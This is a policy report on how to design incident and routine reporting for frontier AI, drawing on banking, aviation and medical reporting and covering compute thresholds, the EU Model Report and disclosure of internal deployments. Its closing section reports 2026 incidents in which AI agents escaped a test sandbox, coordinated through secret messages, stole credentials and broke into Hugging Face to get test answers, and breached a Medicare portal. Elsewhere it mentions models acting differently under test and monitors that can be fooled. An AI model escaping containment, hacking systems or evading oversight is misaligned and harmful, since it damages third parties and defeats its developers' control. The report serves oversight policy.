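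### Bank reports

American banks must file a suspicious activity report when a transaction may involve a crime. They must also report any customer who moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not it looks suspicious. Both reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that lets police and regulators search them. The reports are supposed to reduce crime by helping investigators catch criminals.

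FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports in that year. Of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal division opened, 11.7% began with a filing under these rules, usually a suspicious activity report. FinCEN also reports that in 88.6% of new cases the main suspect appeared in at least one filing. That is weaker evidence, because with so many reports on file, a suspect may well appear in one that helped no one.

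Banks' own figures make reporting look less useful. For *Getting to Effectiveness*, the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of its members about 2017. They had filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports and spent about $2.4 billion on complying with the rules. Among banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports. The true share of useful reports is probably higher, because the institute has an interest in showing waste and a bank may not hear about it when an investigator reads its report in the database.

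The case for cash reports is harder to make. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that banks and other businesses filed about 167 million cash reports in the ten years to 2023. Law enforcement opened 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal. Some agencies also have copies in their own systems, but even including those, law enforcement opened fewer than 3% of the ten years' reports during 2023. The $10,000 reporting threshold dates from 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and an adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% a year.

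A collection of cash reports can be useful even if investigators never open most of them. GAO surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access and got answers from 60%. It estimated that 91% of agencies considered cash reports important to their work. It also asked what they would have done without the reports, which evaluations of reporting rarely cover. About 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% could have done so with similar efficiency.

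Many officials told GAO that the $10,000 threshold also makes criminals easier to catch, because they split up their deposits to stay below it and banks report the splitting as suspicious. This benefit shows up in the reports of suspicious activity rather than in the cash reports. Banks reported more than 900,000 cases of splitting a year from 2019 to 2023.

None of these figures shows that the reports reduced money laundering. The duty applies nationwide, so there are no states without it to compare against, and the agencies keep few records of results. Only 23 agencies told GAO how they tracked their use of cash reports, and just two of those mentioned tracking outcomes.

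A much smaller FinCEN programme has clearer results. It helps victims of online fraud get their money back by quickly passing information to FinCEN's counterparts abroad. In fiscal year 2025 victims and their banks reported losses of $362.6 million through the programme, and its partners froze half of that. By the end of the year $95.5 million had gone back to victims. Without the reports, much of this money would presumably have disappeared. The programme has advantages that most reporting duties lack. The victims want to report, they ask for one specific action, somebody has the power to take it, and the money is easy to count.

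### Pollution and restaurant hygiene

The US Toxics Release Inventory relies on outsiders to act on what companies report. Companies that release more than a set amount of certain toxic chemicals must report the type and quantity to the Environmental Protection Agency, and the public can see the figures. Romanosky and colleagues describe two studies of the effects. Hamilton (1995) found that the first disclosure reduced companies' share prices by 0.3%, an average loss of $4.1 million in a day. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most then reduced their emissions most.

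This suggests that managers responded to investors, but it does not show how much of the reduction would have happened anyway. The companies with the worst figures may also have had the cheapest cuts available, or the most trouble with regulators. Because companies supply the figures, part of a reported reduction may come from a change in how they measure or estimate emissions.

The evidence from restaurants is clearer. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that publishing restaurants' hygiene ratings raised inspection scores and reduced food-borne illness. Customers responded to the ratings by demanding cleaner restaurants. Inspectors produced the ratings, and the illness data provided a separate check on whether hygiene had improved.

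California keeps AI incident reports and summaries of internal risk out of public records, so investors and customers can put pressure on developers only in response to the documents that developers must publish.

### Aviation, railways, cars and medicine

AI researchers hold up aviation as a model more often than any other industry. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Since 1975, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have also been able to report lesser problems voluntarily to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone.

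*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats this system as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. The system has received more than two million reports, produces regular feedback on hazards, and has collected information that no other source had. It has an effect when other people in the industry learn about a hazard and change what they do. Nobody has a good estimate of how many accidents it has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades.

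Aviation shows that reporting can be nearly complete. Dolbeer (2015), cited by Wei and Heim, estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Bird strikes are also easy to recognise, and several people are likely to know about each one.

The American railways tried to copy the NASA system and mostly failed. NASA also runs their version, and it is also confidential, but this was evidently not enough to persuade most railway companies. Only 23 of about 800 joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim say the FAA's system succeeded partly because the FAA involved the aviation industry early in designing it.

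Mandatory reporting can fail when the duty is vague, as it did with car manufacturers. The federal road safety agency did not make clear which documents about safety defects manufacturers had to hand over. During its investigations, manufacturers denied that defects existed, gave misleading answers, or argued that the problems were unrelated to safety. One later recalled cars for the same problem the agency had identified.

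In medicine, a legal duty produces reports. By one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, device manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the main database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because the law requires it. Wei and Heim also cite evidence that letting users report to regulators improves product safety. But a count of reports does not show how many patients a regulator protected by changing a warning or withdrawing a product, or how many of those changes a manufacturer would have made on its own.

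### Seven choices in designing a system

To draw lessons for AI, Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each reporting system in terms of seven choices.

| Choice | Options | What the nine industries suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding companies accountable | One system rarely does both well, because punishment discourages candour |
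| Who sends and receives reports | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties; various levels of government | Several channels catch more incidents; people trust an agency that cannot punish them |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Each may need different handling, though one event can involve all of them |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to a hazard, near miss, actual harm | Near misses are far more common than serious harm and teach similar lessons |
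| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Duties usually cover severe harm, and voluntary channels cover the rest |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Individuals often fear reprisals; mandatory company reports are usually open or confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Somebody has to investigate and make changes before a report does any good |

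A reporting regime's goal affects most of the other choices in its design. An engineer who describes a mistake so that others can avoid it will want assurance that the agency won't use the description against anyone, but an agency that wants to punish negligence needs names and evidence. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government with both aims may need two systems. Aviation has two, with accident reports going to the regulator and reports of lesser problems going to NASA.

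California's SB 53 partly resembles these systems, since it requires reports of severe events and gives the public a channel for reporting. The reports go to an emergency management agency, which might win AI companies' trust more easily because it has no long history of regulating them. But SB 53 has no equivalent of NASA's confidential channel for reporting small failures.

Wei and Heim selected industries that already had robust reporting systems, so their study is a good guide to the available designs. It can't show that a given design reduces harm, because all nine industries might share a feature that does nothing. Some of the lessons are still persuasive without a measured effect because the cases show the mechanism, as with the car manufacturers and the vague definition.

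### Whether the results carry over to AI

Proposals for AI reporting have borrowed heavily from these industries. The US government's National AI Advisory Committee recommended a system like the FDA's, though Wei and Heim note that other commentators more often prefer the FAA's. Kolt and colleagues hope reporting will help give AI developers a safety culture more like aviation's. India's official 2025 guidelines propose a national database to which companies could report AI incidents without fear of a penalty. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), India is the only one of the twenty that leaves out penalties on purpose. Some of the others apply existing reporting rules, such as those for financial firms, to AI. That saves time, because the regulator already has powers over the companies and the companies know where to report.

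The AI industry is much smaller than banking. About 335,000 businesses and other filers send reports to FinCEN, while the Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies would file its quarterly AI reports. A competent office could read every routine report from so few companies. Incident reports could still overwhelm it if the definition of an incident were too broad or if many members of the public used the reporting system. Bommasani and colleagues warn designers to weigh the reliability of reports against the cost of processing them.

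A small industry also makes it harder to hide where a report came from. NASA can protect a pilot by removing the name, because there are so many pilots. If only a handful of companies make leading models, competitors may guess which one was responsible from the description of an unusual failure. New York's plan to publish an annual summary without company names will have this problem. AI developers are also fierce rivals and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which barely exist in AI. For these reasons, Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would join a voluntary system as readily as aviation did, and the railways' response supports their view. A legal duty therefore looks like the safer choice for frontier developers.

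The cause of an AI failure is often harder to identify than the cause of a bird strike. The fault may lie in the model, the application built on it, the tools it was using or the instructions it received, and different companies may be responsible for each. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that existing reporting frameworks differ in how much information about causes they require. The European Commission asks for relatively little at first and doesn't require the definite cause until the final report. Developers may also never hear about a failure. In a European survey of people who had problems with consumer products, 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. If AI users behave the same way, most complaints will go to the company that runs the application, which may not be a frontier developer or have any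 duty to report.

Models also change faster than aircraft or dams. A finding about a type of aircraft can be useful for decades, but by the time an office has studied a failure in one model, the developer may have replaced that model. Wei and Heim add that unsafe behaviour in a model appears only some of the time and is harder to remove than a security flaw, which a company can often patch. The lessons most likely to last are about how companies work. The lesson from Anthropic's visa applications, for example, is about how to set up a test, so it will apply to the next model too.

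The most serious difficulty is that lawmakers worry about harms that have rarely or never happened. Romanosky and colleagues could count identity thefts because there were hundreds of thousands of them. No similar data exist for attacks with AI-designed weapons or for models that escape human control. Other industries deal with rare disasters by studying near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Wei and Heim say that near misses in AI will be similarly valuable only if the proportions are similar. AI engineers may also fail to recognise a near miss for a disaster nobody has seen, whereas hospital staff know what a wrong dose is.

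Harm can also build up gradually, without any single event that seems worth reporting. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that current AI frameworks systematically under-detect incidents, and proposes monitoring continuing harms against a set tolerance. Financial regulators already do something like this by requiring firms to group their incidents to look for common causes, and to decide in advance how much disruption they can tolerate. None of the AI-specific rules in the twenty-jurisdiction study goes as far.

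With so few serious incidents, even a successful AI reporting law might never show up in the statistics. Suppose there were ten serious incidents a year and a law reduced them to nine. Comparing T years before the law with T years after it, the expected difference would be T incidents, with a standard error of √(19T) from random variation. The difference would reach twice its standard error, a common test for ruling out chance, only after 76 years on each side. If the law halved the incidents to five a year, about two and a half years on each side would be enough. Both calculations assume that the office knows about every incident and that nothing else changes, and neither assumption would hold for AI.

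Lawmakers should therefore not expect the kind of proof Kesari looked for. They can ask for evidence of what the reports led to, such as how often a report prompted an official to warn someone, a developer to fix a model, or a company to delay a release, and whether that would have happened without the report. The office would have to record this from its first report onward. Most of the agencies using bank reports never kept such records.

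## Choosing who reports and what routine reports contain

Lawmakers have to choose who sends routine reports before anyone can know which models will turn out to be dangerous. Most have based the choice on training compute, sometimes combined with the size of the company. They differ far more over what the reports contain. The European Union expects a long document at each release, while California expects a summary every three months and lets the company decide most of what goes in it.

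### Which companies a law covers

The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal covered any company that planned a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or that had a computing cluster that could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, with machines linked at more than 300 gigabits a second. A cluster at that threshold would take just under 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed, or about a month at 40% of full speed. The cluster test therefore covered companies that could complete such a training run quickly, even if they had no stated plan to do so.

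California uses the same figure of 10²⁶ operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, defines a frontier developer as a company that has started a training run it intends to take past that figure. Only large frontier developers have to report on risk, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Illinois uses the same revenue figure, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

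New York's original RAISE Act covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, but the final version adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The California legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies "behind the frontier". Revenue is an awkward way to identify them, because a company can be at the frontier before it sells anything. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no customers could train one of the world's most capable models without ever having to send California a summary of its risks. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, avoids this problem because it uses spending instead. It would cover developers that have trained, or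 begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Spending is a better guide to what a company can build, though officials would find it harder to check than the revenue of a company that publishes its accounts.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on grounds such as its abilities or number of users. Revenue is not a criterion. Providers of less powerful general-purpose models do not have to file routine reports, but those that sign the Code of Practice must keep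 technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request, as Kyrychenko and colleagues explain. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless they pose systemic risk.

The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models before release apparently has no numerical test. It reportedly applies to closed-source models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Fortune, 2026) cites a source who said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A company cannot tell from those terms whether its next model qualifies. Excluding open models is also hard to justify on safety grounds, since nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights.

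### A capable model that most tests miss

Distillation makes a capable model cheaply by training it on the outputs of a stronger one, often called the teacher. In a hypothetical example, a start-up buys text generated by a leading company's model and trains a smaller model on it. Training takes 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and the teacher uses another 6 × 10²⁴ to generate the text. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the start-up's training costs about $7 million and could be done in two months on about 2,400 chips.

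The start-up's model uses 5% of the compute that would bring it under the American state laws, and its cluster is about a fortieth of the size at which the Commerce Department's proposal required reporting. Officials will therefore get no routine report on the model, even if it is nearly as good as its teacher at finding software vulnerabilities.

Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that New York's original Act also covered models made by distilling a frontier model, if the compute cost more than $5 million. But the Act's main duties fell on "large developers", which had to have spent over $100 million in total on training compute, so they would have applied to a large company's distilled models but not to the start-up's. California's definition, which New York later adopted, has no clause on distillation.

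The EU's rules might cover the start-up, because the AI Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate synthetic data (training data produced by a model). Including the teacher model's computation brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the EU's threshold. However, the start-up may not know how much computation its supplier used, so it may not realise it has to notify anyone. If the teacher model's computation did not count, the rules would apply only if the Commission designated the start-up's model.

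| Regime or proposal | Training compute | Company size | Would it cover the start-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, 2024 proposal | More than 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ a second | No test | No |
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in revenue for the fullest duties | No |
| New York's original Act | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million; over $5 million for a model distilled from a frontier model | Over $100 million spent on training compute in total | No, although its definition covers the model |
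| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | No test | Yes, if the teacher's computation counts; otherwise only by designation |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026 proposal | At least 10²⁶ operations | At least $100 million spent on training in the past year | No |

Large companies' small models can also fall outside the reporting requirements. If a frontier developer distils its best model into one that uses fewer than 10²⁶ operations, SB 53 does not treat the result as a frontier model. The law encourages but does not require the company to report incidents involving such models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended choosing developers rather than individual models for review, because a system's capabilities depend on the underlying model, the software around it and the computation available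 to it. A law built this way would also cover a frontier developer's smaller models, but it would still not cover the start-up.

The distillation example illustrates the general objection to compute, that it measures how much work went into a model and not what the model can do. Training methods improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Companies can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, which adds nothing to its training compute. Compute can also overstate the danger, since a company could use 10²⁶ operations to train a model with no dangerous abilities.

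The main argument for a compute threshold is still that a company can estimate compute in advance, whereas by the time anyone can test a model's abilities, the company may already be using it. SB 53 tells the state's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the definitions, to look for a simple test that lets companies know early whether the law covers them and that outsiders can check. Compute does well on simplicity and early notice. Outsiders can only estimate it, but they would find a test based on the developer's own evaluations even harder to check.

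A harmless model above the threshold means some paperwork for its developer, but the government gets no report on a dangerous model below it. This favours a fairly low threshold, a short initial report, and a power to designate models that turn out to be more capable than their compute suggests. The EU has a lower threshold than California and can designate models. California has no such power, and its Department of Technology can only recommend changes for the legislature to make, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the regulator revise the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually define frontier models by their capabilities, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

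### The EU's Model Report

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to write a Model Report on each model with systemic risk. The Code's safety and security chapter lists five categories of information for the report.

The company first describes the model's design, abilities and tendencies, how it trained the model and on what data, and how the model differs from its other models. It describes each version it offers or uses, because versions can have different safeguards. It also supplies the principles it wants the model to follow, the topics on which the model should refuse to help, and the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's. It must describe how people have used the model so far, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models".

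The company must then justify its view that the risks of going ahead are acceptable, list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it reached the decision and whether outsiders contributed. The list of conditions may be the most useful part of the document. If a company says a model's risks are acceptable because the model cannot complete a certain kind of cyberattack without expert help, officials know they should reopen the question when a test shows that it can.

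The longest part covers the risk assessment. The company reports all results of relevant evaluations, how it ran and scored them, and what it did to bring out the model's full abilities. It compares the risk with and without safeguards. It also describes those safeguards and their limits, how it protects the weights, and how it expects to develop the model over the next six months.

For each evaluation, the company supplies at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five examples are enough to see whether a test made sense but not to estimate how often a model misbehaves. A model that misbehaved 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing five clean examples. The AI Office can ask for more, and should whenever the failure rate matters.

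The company also attaches any reports by independent evaluators and security reviewers. If it used no outside evaluator, it must justify that choice. Finally, it describes developments that could change the risk from AI more widely, such as training methods that produce more capable models with the same computation, or changes that make a model's written reasoning harder for people to follow. If the Commission learned of a much more efficient training method, for instance, it would know that its compute threshold was becoming less reliable.

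The AI Office gets the report by the time the company puts the model on the EU market. A company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report and take up to 15 more business days to deliver the full one. Officials may therefore first see the full test results three weeks after release. If the EU wanted them to use those results in deciding whether the release should go ahead, it would have to require the full report earlier.

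After release, the company must update the report when it has reason to think the justification no longer holds. Such reasons include a serious incident, a near miss, new tools that make the model more capable, or a better test that casts doubt on the old results. If a planned change to the model requires an update, the company must finish the update before the changed version reaches customers. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. The company must give the AI Office each update within five business days of confirming it.

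### California's quarterly summaries

SB 53 specifies much less about the contents of routine reports. Large frontier developers must send Cal OES their summaries of internal risk every three months, unless they tell the office in writing that they will follow another reasonable schedule. New York also requires quarterly summaries.

The statute does not list what a summary must contain, so a company could send a paragraph saying that it had assessed the risk and found it low. The company must follow its published framework, which has to cover internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. But the company writes the framework itself, and if the framework is vague, the summaries can be too.

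California's public reports are more specific, but much of the required information is of little use for safety. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, every frontier developer must publish its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators and other steps they took under their framework. In the EU, by contrast, similar information goes directly to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York requires identical transparency reports, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety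 Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes nearly the same list in Illinois. Many companies already publish system cards, which describe a new model and its tests, and can use them to meet these requirements.

The EU's report is detailed, but it is due when a model goes on sale, so a company could use a powerful model in-house for months before writing one. Companies send California summaries throughout that period, but these may contain very little. A regime could require most of the EU report's contents, but on California's schedule.

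### What to ask about internal use

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe that neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's Code specifies what companies should disclose about models they use internally. Their paper, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, proposes a list of questions that could fill the gap in California's law.

Charnock and colleagues define internally deployed models more broadly than usual. They count any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, writing training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the company's core systems, even if the public can also use it. Other researchers count a model only if nobody outside the company can use it. The broader definition makes sense for the risks Charnock and colleagues have in mind, because a model that can alter the training of its successor is no less dangerous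 when the public can use it too. They treat unreleased models as a separate concern, since outsiders find it especially hard to judge what those models can do.

| Category | What the company would report | What officials could learn | Risks of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and where they are stronger; scores on a few benchmarks; share of computing power used to run them | How fast internal progress is, and what safety training a model probably had | Competitors learn about research strategy and may speed up in response |
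| Usage | Tasks the models do; how long they work without human steering; share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | How much damage an internal failure could do | Competitors learn working methods; the company may face criticism |
| Safeguards | Monitoring and other controls; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misbehaviour | Whether the company would catch a model acting against it | Attackers, or a misbehaving model, learn how to avoid the controls |
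| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour; how the company reviews its rules | Whether someone is in charge, and which insiders could misuse a model | Weak practices embarrass the company, which may stop looking for them |

Most of these risks come from publication, so Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing short summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators through secure channels. A company could tell the regulator at once that a new model is a variant of an older one, and tell the public a little later. It could give computing figures in a form that shows the trend but not the totals. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that confidentiality cannot protect a company from a regulator who finds its practices inadequate, but they think companies gain overall from finding their weaknesses early.

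Their best evidence that outside scrutiny finds weaknesses is a hands-on test, which is more intrusive than a report. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A written description of the monitoring might have shown him where to start, but he found the flaws by attacking the real system.

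For companies that would resist the full list, Charnock and colleagues select four priorities:

- what worrying behaviour the company monitors its models for, and how it plans to respond;
- how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models;
- what safeguards apply to internal models;
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

They chose these partly because answering them would be little burden on companies. But the selection covers which safeguards exist, not whether anyone has tried to defeat them. A company can truthfully report that it monitors every action its models take, even if a model could easily fool the monitor. The full list includes a question about attempts to defeat safeguards, and a regulator with room for a fifth item should add it.

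Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's internal use changes significantly. A fixed date is easier to enforce, but a report triggered by a change is more likely to contain something new. Deciding what counts as significant is difficult. In one proposal they discuss, a company would report whenever a change invalidates its last published safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A large increase in ability would then require a full report, while a quarter without major changes would require little more than confirmation that the safety case still held. They would also require a report of any new privileged task, even if the company thought its safety case already covered it. Otherwise the company could start using a model for something quite different without telling anyone.

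Reporting would take the most work at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and decide who will gather the information. Charnock and colleagues expect later reports to take much less work, because developers already produce many of the test results and documents. They did not estimate how much staff time or money reporting would require.

### Reporting how AI builds new models

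AI companies increasingly use models to write code, run experiments and design other models. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes requiring separate reports on this automation of AI research, for three reasons. Faster research could increase every other risk before regulators had time to revise their standards. People also oversee the work less as automation grows, so good reporting will be harder to set up later. And researchers disagree about whether AI that improves AI would lead to runaway progress or stall, and most of the evidence is inside companies that have reasons to keep it private.

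The reporting schedule in the group's August 2026 plan is based on American securities law, which requires listed companies to report every quarter and also when something important happens in between. AI developers would file quarterly reports on automation and report any material change within four business days of discovering it. Congress would set the broad categories of information, and the regulator would write the measurement rules. Most of the filings would be confidential, with public summaries only of the part on safety, evaluation and oversight.

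The reports would rest on figures an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power used for research that AI does on its own. Companies' own estimates, such as the hours of human work AI replaced, would only supplement them. This priority is sensible because such estimates can be hard to compare. Anthropic has said its staff became four times as productive on average with its Mythos Preview model, but an official could not compare that with another company's figure without knowing how each company had measured it.

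Even a figure that auditors can check may not show how fast research is moving. AI that uses 60% of a company's research computing could be making rapid discoveries or running thousands of useless experiments. Officials would also need a measure of results, such as how much computation the company now needs to reach a given level of ability.

The plan also covers whether human oversight is "meaningful". Its criteria are whether people can and do step in before AI's work enters the wider research process, whether they have time to assess it given its amount and speed, whether they have enough information to judge its safety, and whether the rules leave them in control of important decisions. Companies would report what share of AI's unsupervised work a person examined.

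That share needs context. Suppose AI makes 10,000 changes to a company's training code in a quarter and ten of them are harmful. If people review a random 5% of the changes and recognise every harmful one they see, they still have about a 60% chance of missing all ten. Reviewing 25% would reduce that chance to about 6%. Random checking is also as likely to pick a change to a button's colour as a change to the safety training, so the form should ask separately about the parts of the system where a harmful change would matter most.

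In October 2026 the group proposed its own framework, which DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, describes as giving Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. Similarly, Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* calls on Congress to require transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research, and recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI.

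Until recently it was unclear what the government could do with such reports, beyond adjusting its other rules. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft before Congress, would change that. It would let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities or the resources that go into developing them, and require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could hardly set or enforce such a limit without regular figures on automation. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait given the pace of progress. A reporting duty could start sooner, and would give CAISI a record of what was normal before it had to choose a limit.

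### Which items could change a decision

One way to shorten a reporting form is to ask what an official would do differently after reading each answer. The table applies that test to eight items that appear in these regimes and proposals, or that companies might offer.

| Item | Decision it could inform |
|---|---|
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities, with and without safeguards | Whether to delay a release or set conditions on it |
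| Conditions under which the company's justification would fail | When to review the model again |
| How the company protects its weights | Whether to help the company improve its security, or require it to |
| How far internal models are ahead of public ones | How soon other agencies need to strengthen their defences |
| Share of changes to the training process that experts review | Whether to inspect the company or require more human review |
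| Languages the model supports | Which languages to use when testing its safeguards |
| The company's website and the model's release date | **None** |
| A statement that the risk is acceptable, without reasons | **None** |

The website and release date are harmless, since they take a minute to fill in and help officials file the report. An unexplained statement that the risk is acceptable is worse than no statement, because a busy reader may mistake it for evidence. The EU avoids this problem by requiring the reasons.

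An item can also be useless because the office that receives it lacks the power to act on it. California's office has no power to delay a release, so it could at most use test results to warn others, such as hospitals or power companies, and only if it is free to share them. Lawmakers should therefore check each item on the form against the receiving office's powers, and either drop the items it cannot use or give it the power to use them.

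Test results need more explanation than any other item on the form. Suppose a company reports that its model succeeded in 5% of attempts to break into a simulated computer network. The official needs to know how many attempts a real attacker could make. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, an attacker who tried 50 times would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The official also needs to know which tools the model had, how long it could work, and whether anyone skilled had tried to get the best performance out of it. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so the company should say whether it checked for that.

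The report also has to specify which version of the model produced the result. Companies often keep training a model after its first tests or connect it to new tools, so the version on sale may be able to do things the tested version could not. If a report gives only the product's name, the official cannot tell whether the score still applies.

The safeguards matter because a model can fail a test either by refusing to attack the network or by trying and not being good enough. If the 5% is low because of refusals, it may rise sharply once someone bypasses the safeguards, as Amazon did with Claude Fable 5, or steals the weights and removes the safeguards. If the model lacks the ability, bypassing the safeguards will not help an attacker. An official deciding how carefully a company should guard its weights therefore needs the result without safeguards, while an official deciding whether ordinary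 customers can safely use the model needs the results both with and without them.

Even a well-described test becomes less useful as models improve. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research and software engineering, but note that the most capable models may already be close to the top of the scale. Once they all score near 100%, officials can't tell from the results which is more capable or whether the next one is a big advance. A law that named particular tests could leave officials collecting uninformative scores for years. It would be better for the law to name the abilities that matter, such as finding software vulnerabilities or automating AI research, and let the office that receives the reports replace tests when they become too easy.

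## Defining the incidents that must be reported, and the deadline

Routine reports describe how a company expects its models to behave, and incident reports cover the occasions when they behave differently. There were many such occasions in 2026. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies that say their models escaped from tests over the summer and hacked real organisations or websites. California already required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but none of these events clearly met the definition. New York's and Illinois's laws use the same definition, so they will have the same gap.

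### Four incidents of 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe how the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Apparently nobody had told them to. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and that 700 joined the attack. The agents collected passwords and access keys and spread through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox*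 (2026).

The Californian broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in without help, several days before OpenAI realised that its own test was the source. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). OpenAI says it didn't know about the breach until Hugging Face's disclosure. But it has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and the outside investigators it later let in could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, so outsiders still don't know how much OpenAI could have worked out in May. OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the breach. The attack injured nobody, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited.

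In another case, an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that after discovering the breach, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Fischer and Presta describe no damage from this breach and say that most agent attacks reported so far exposed no personal data.

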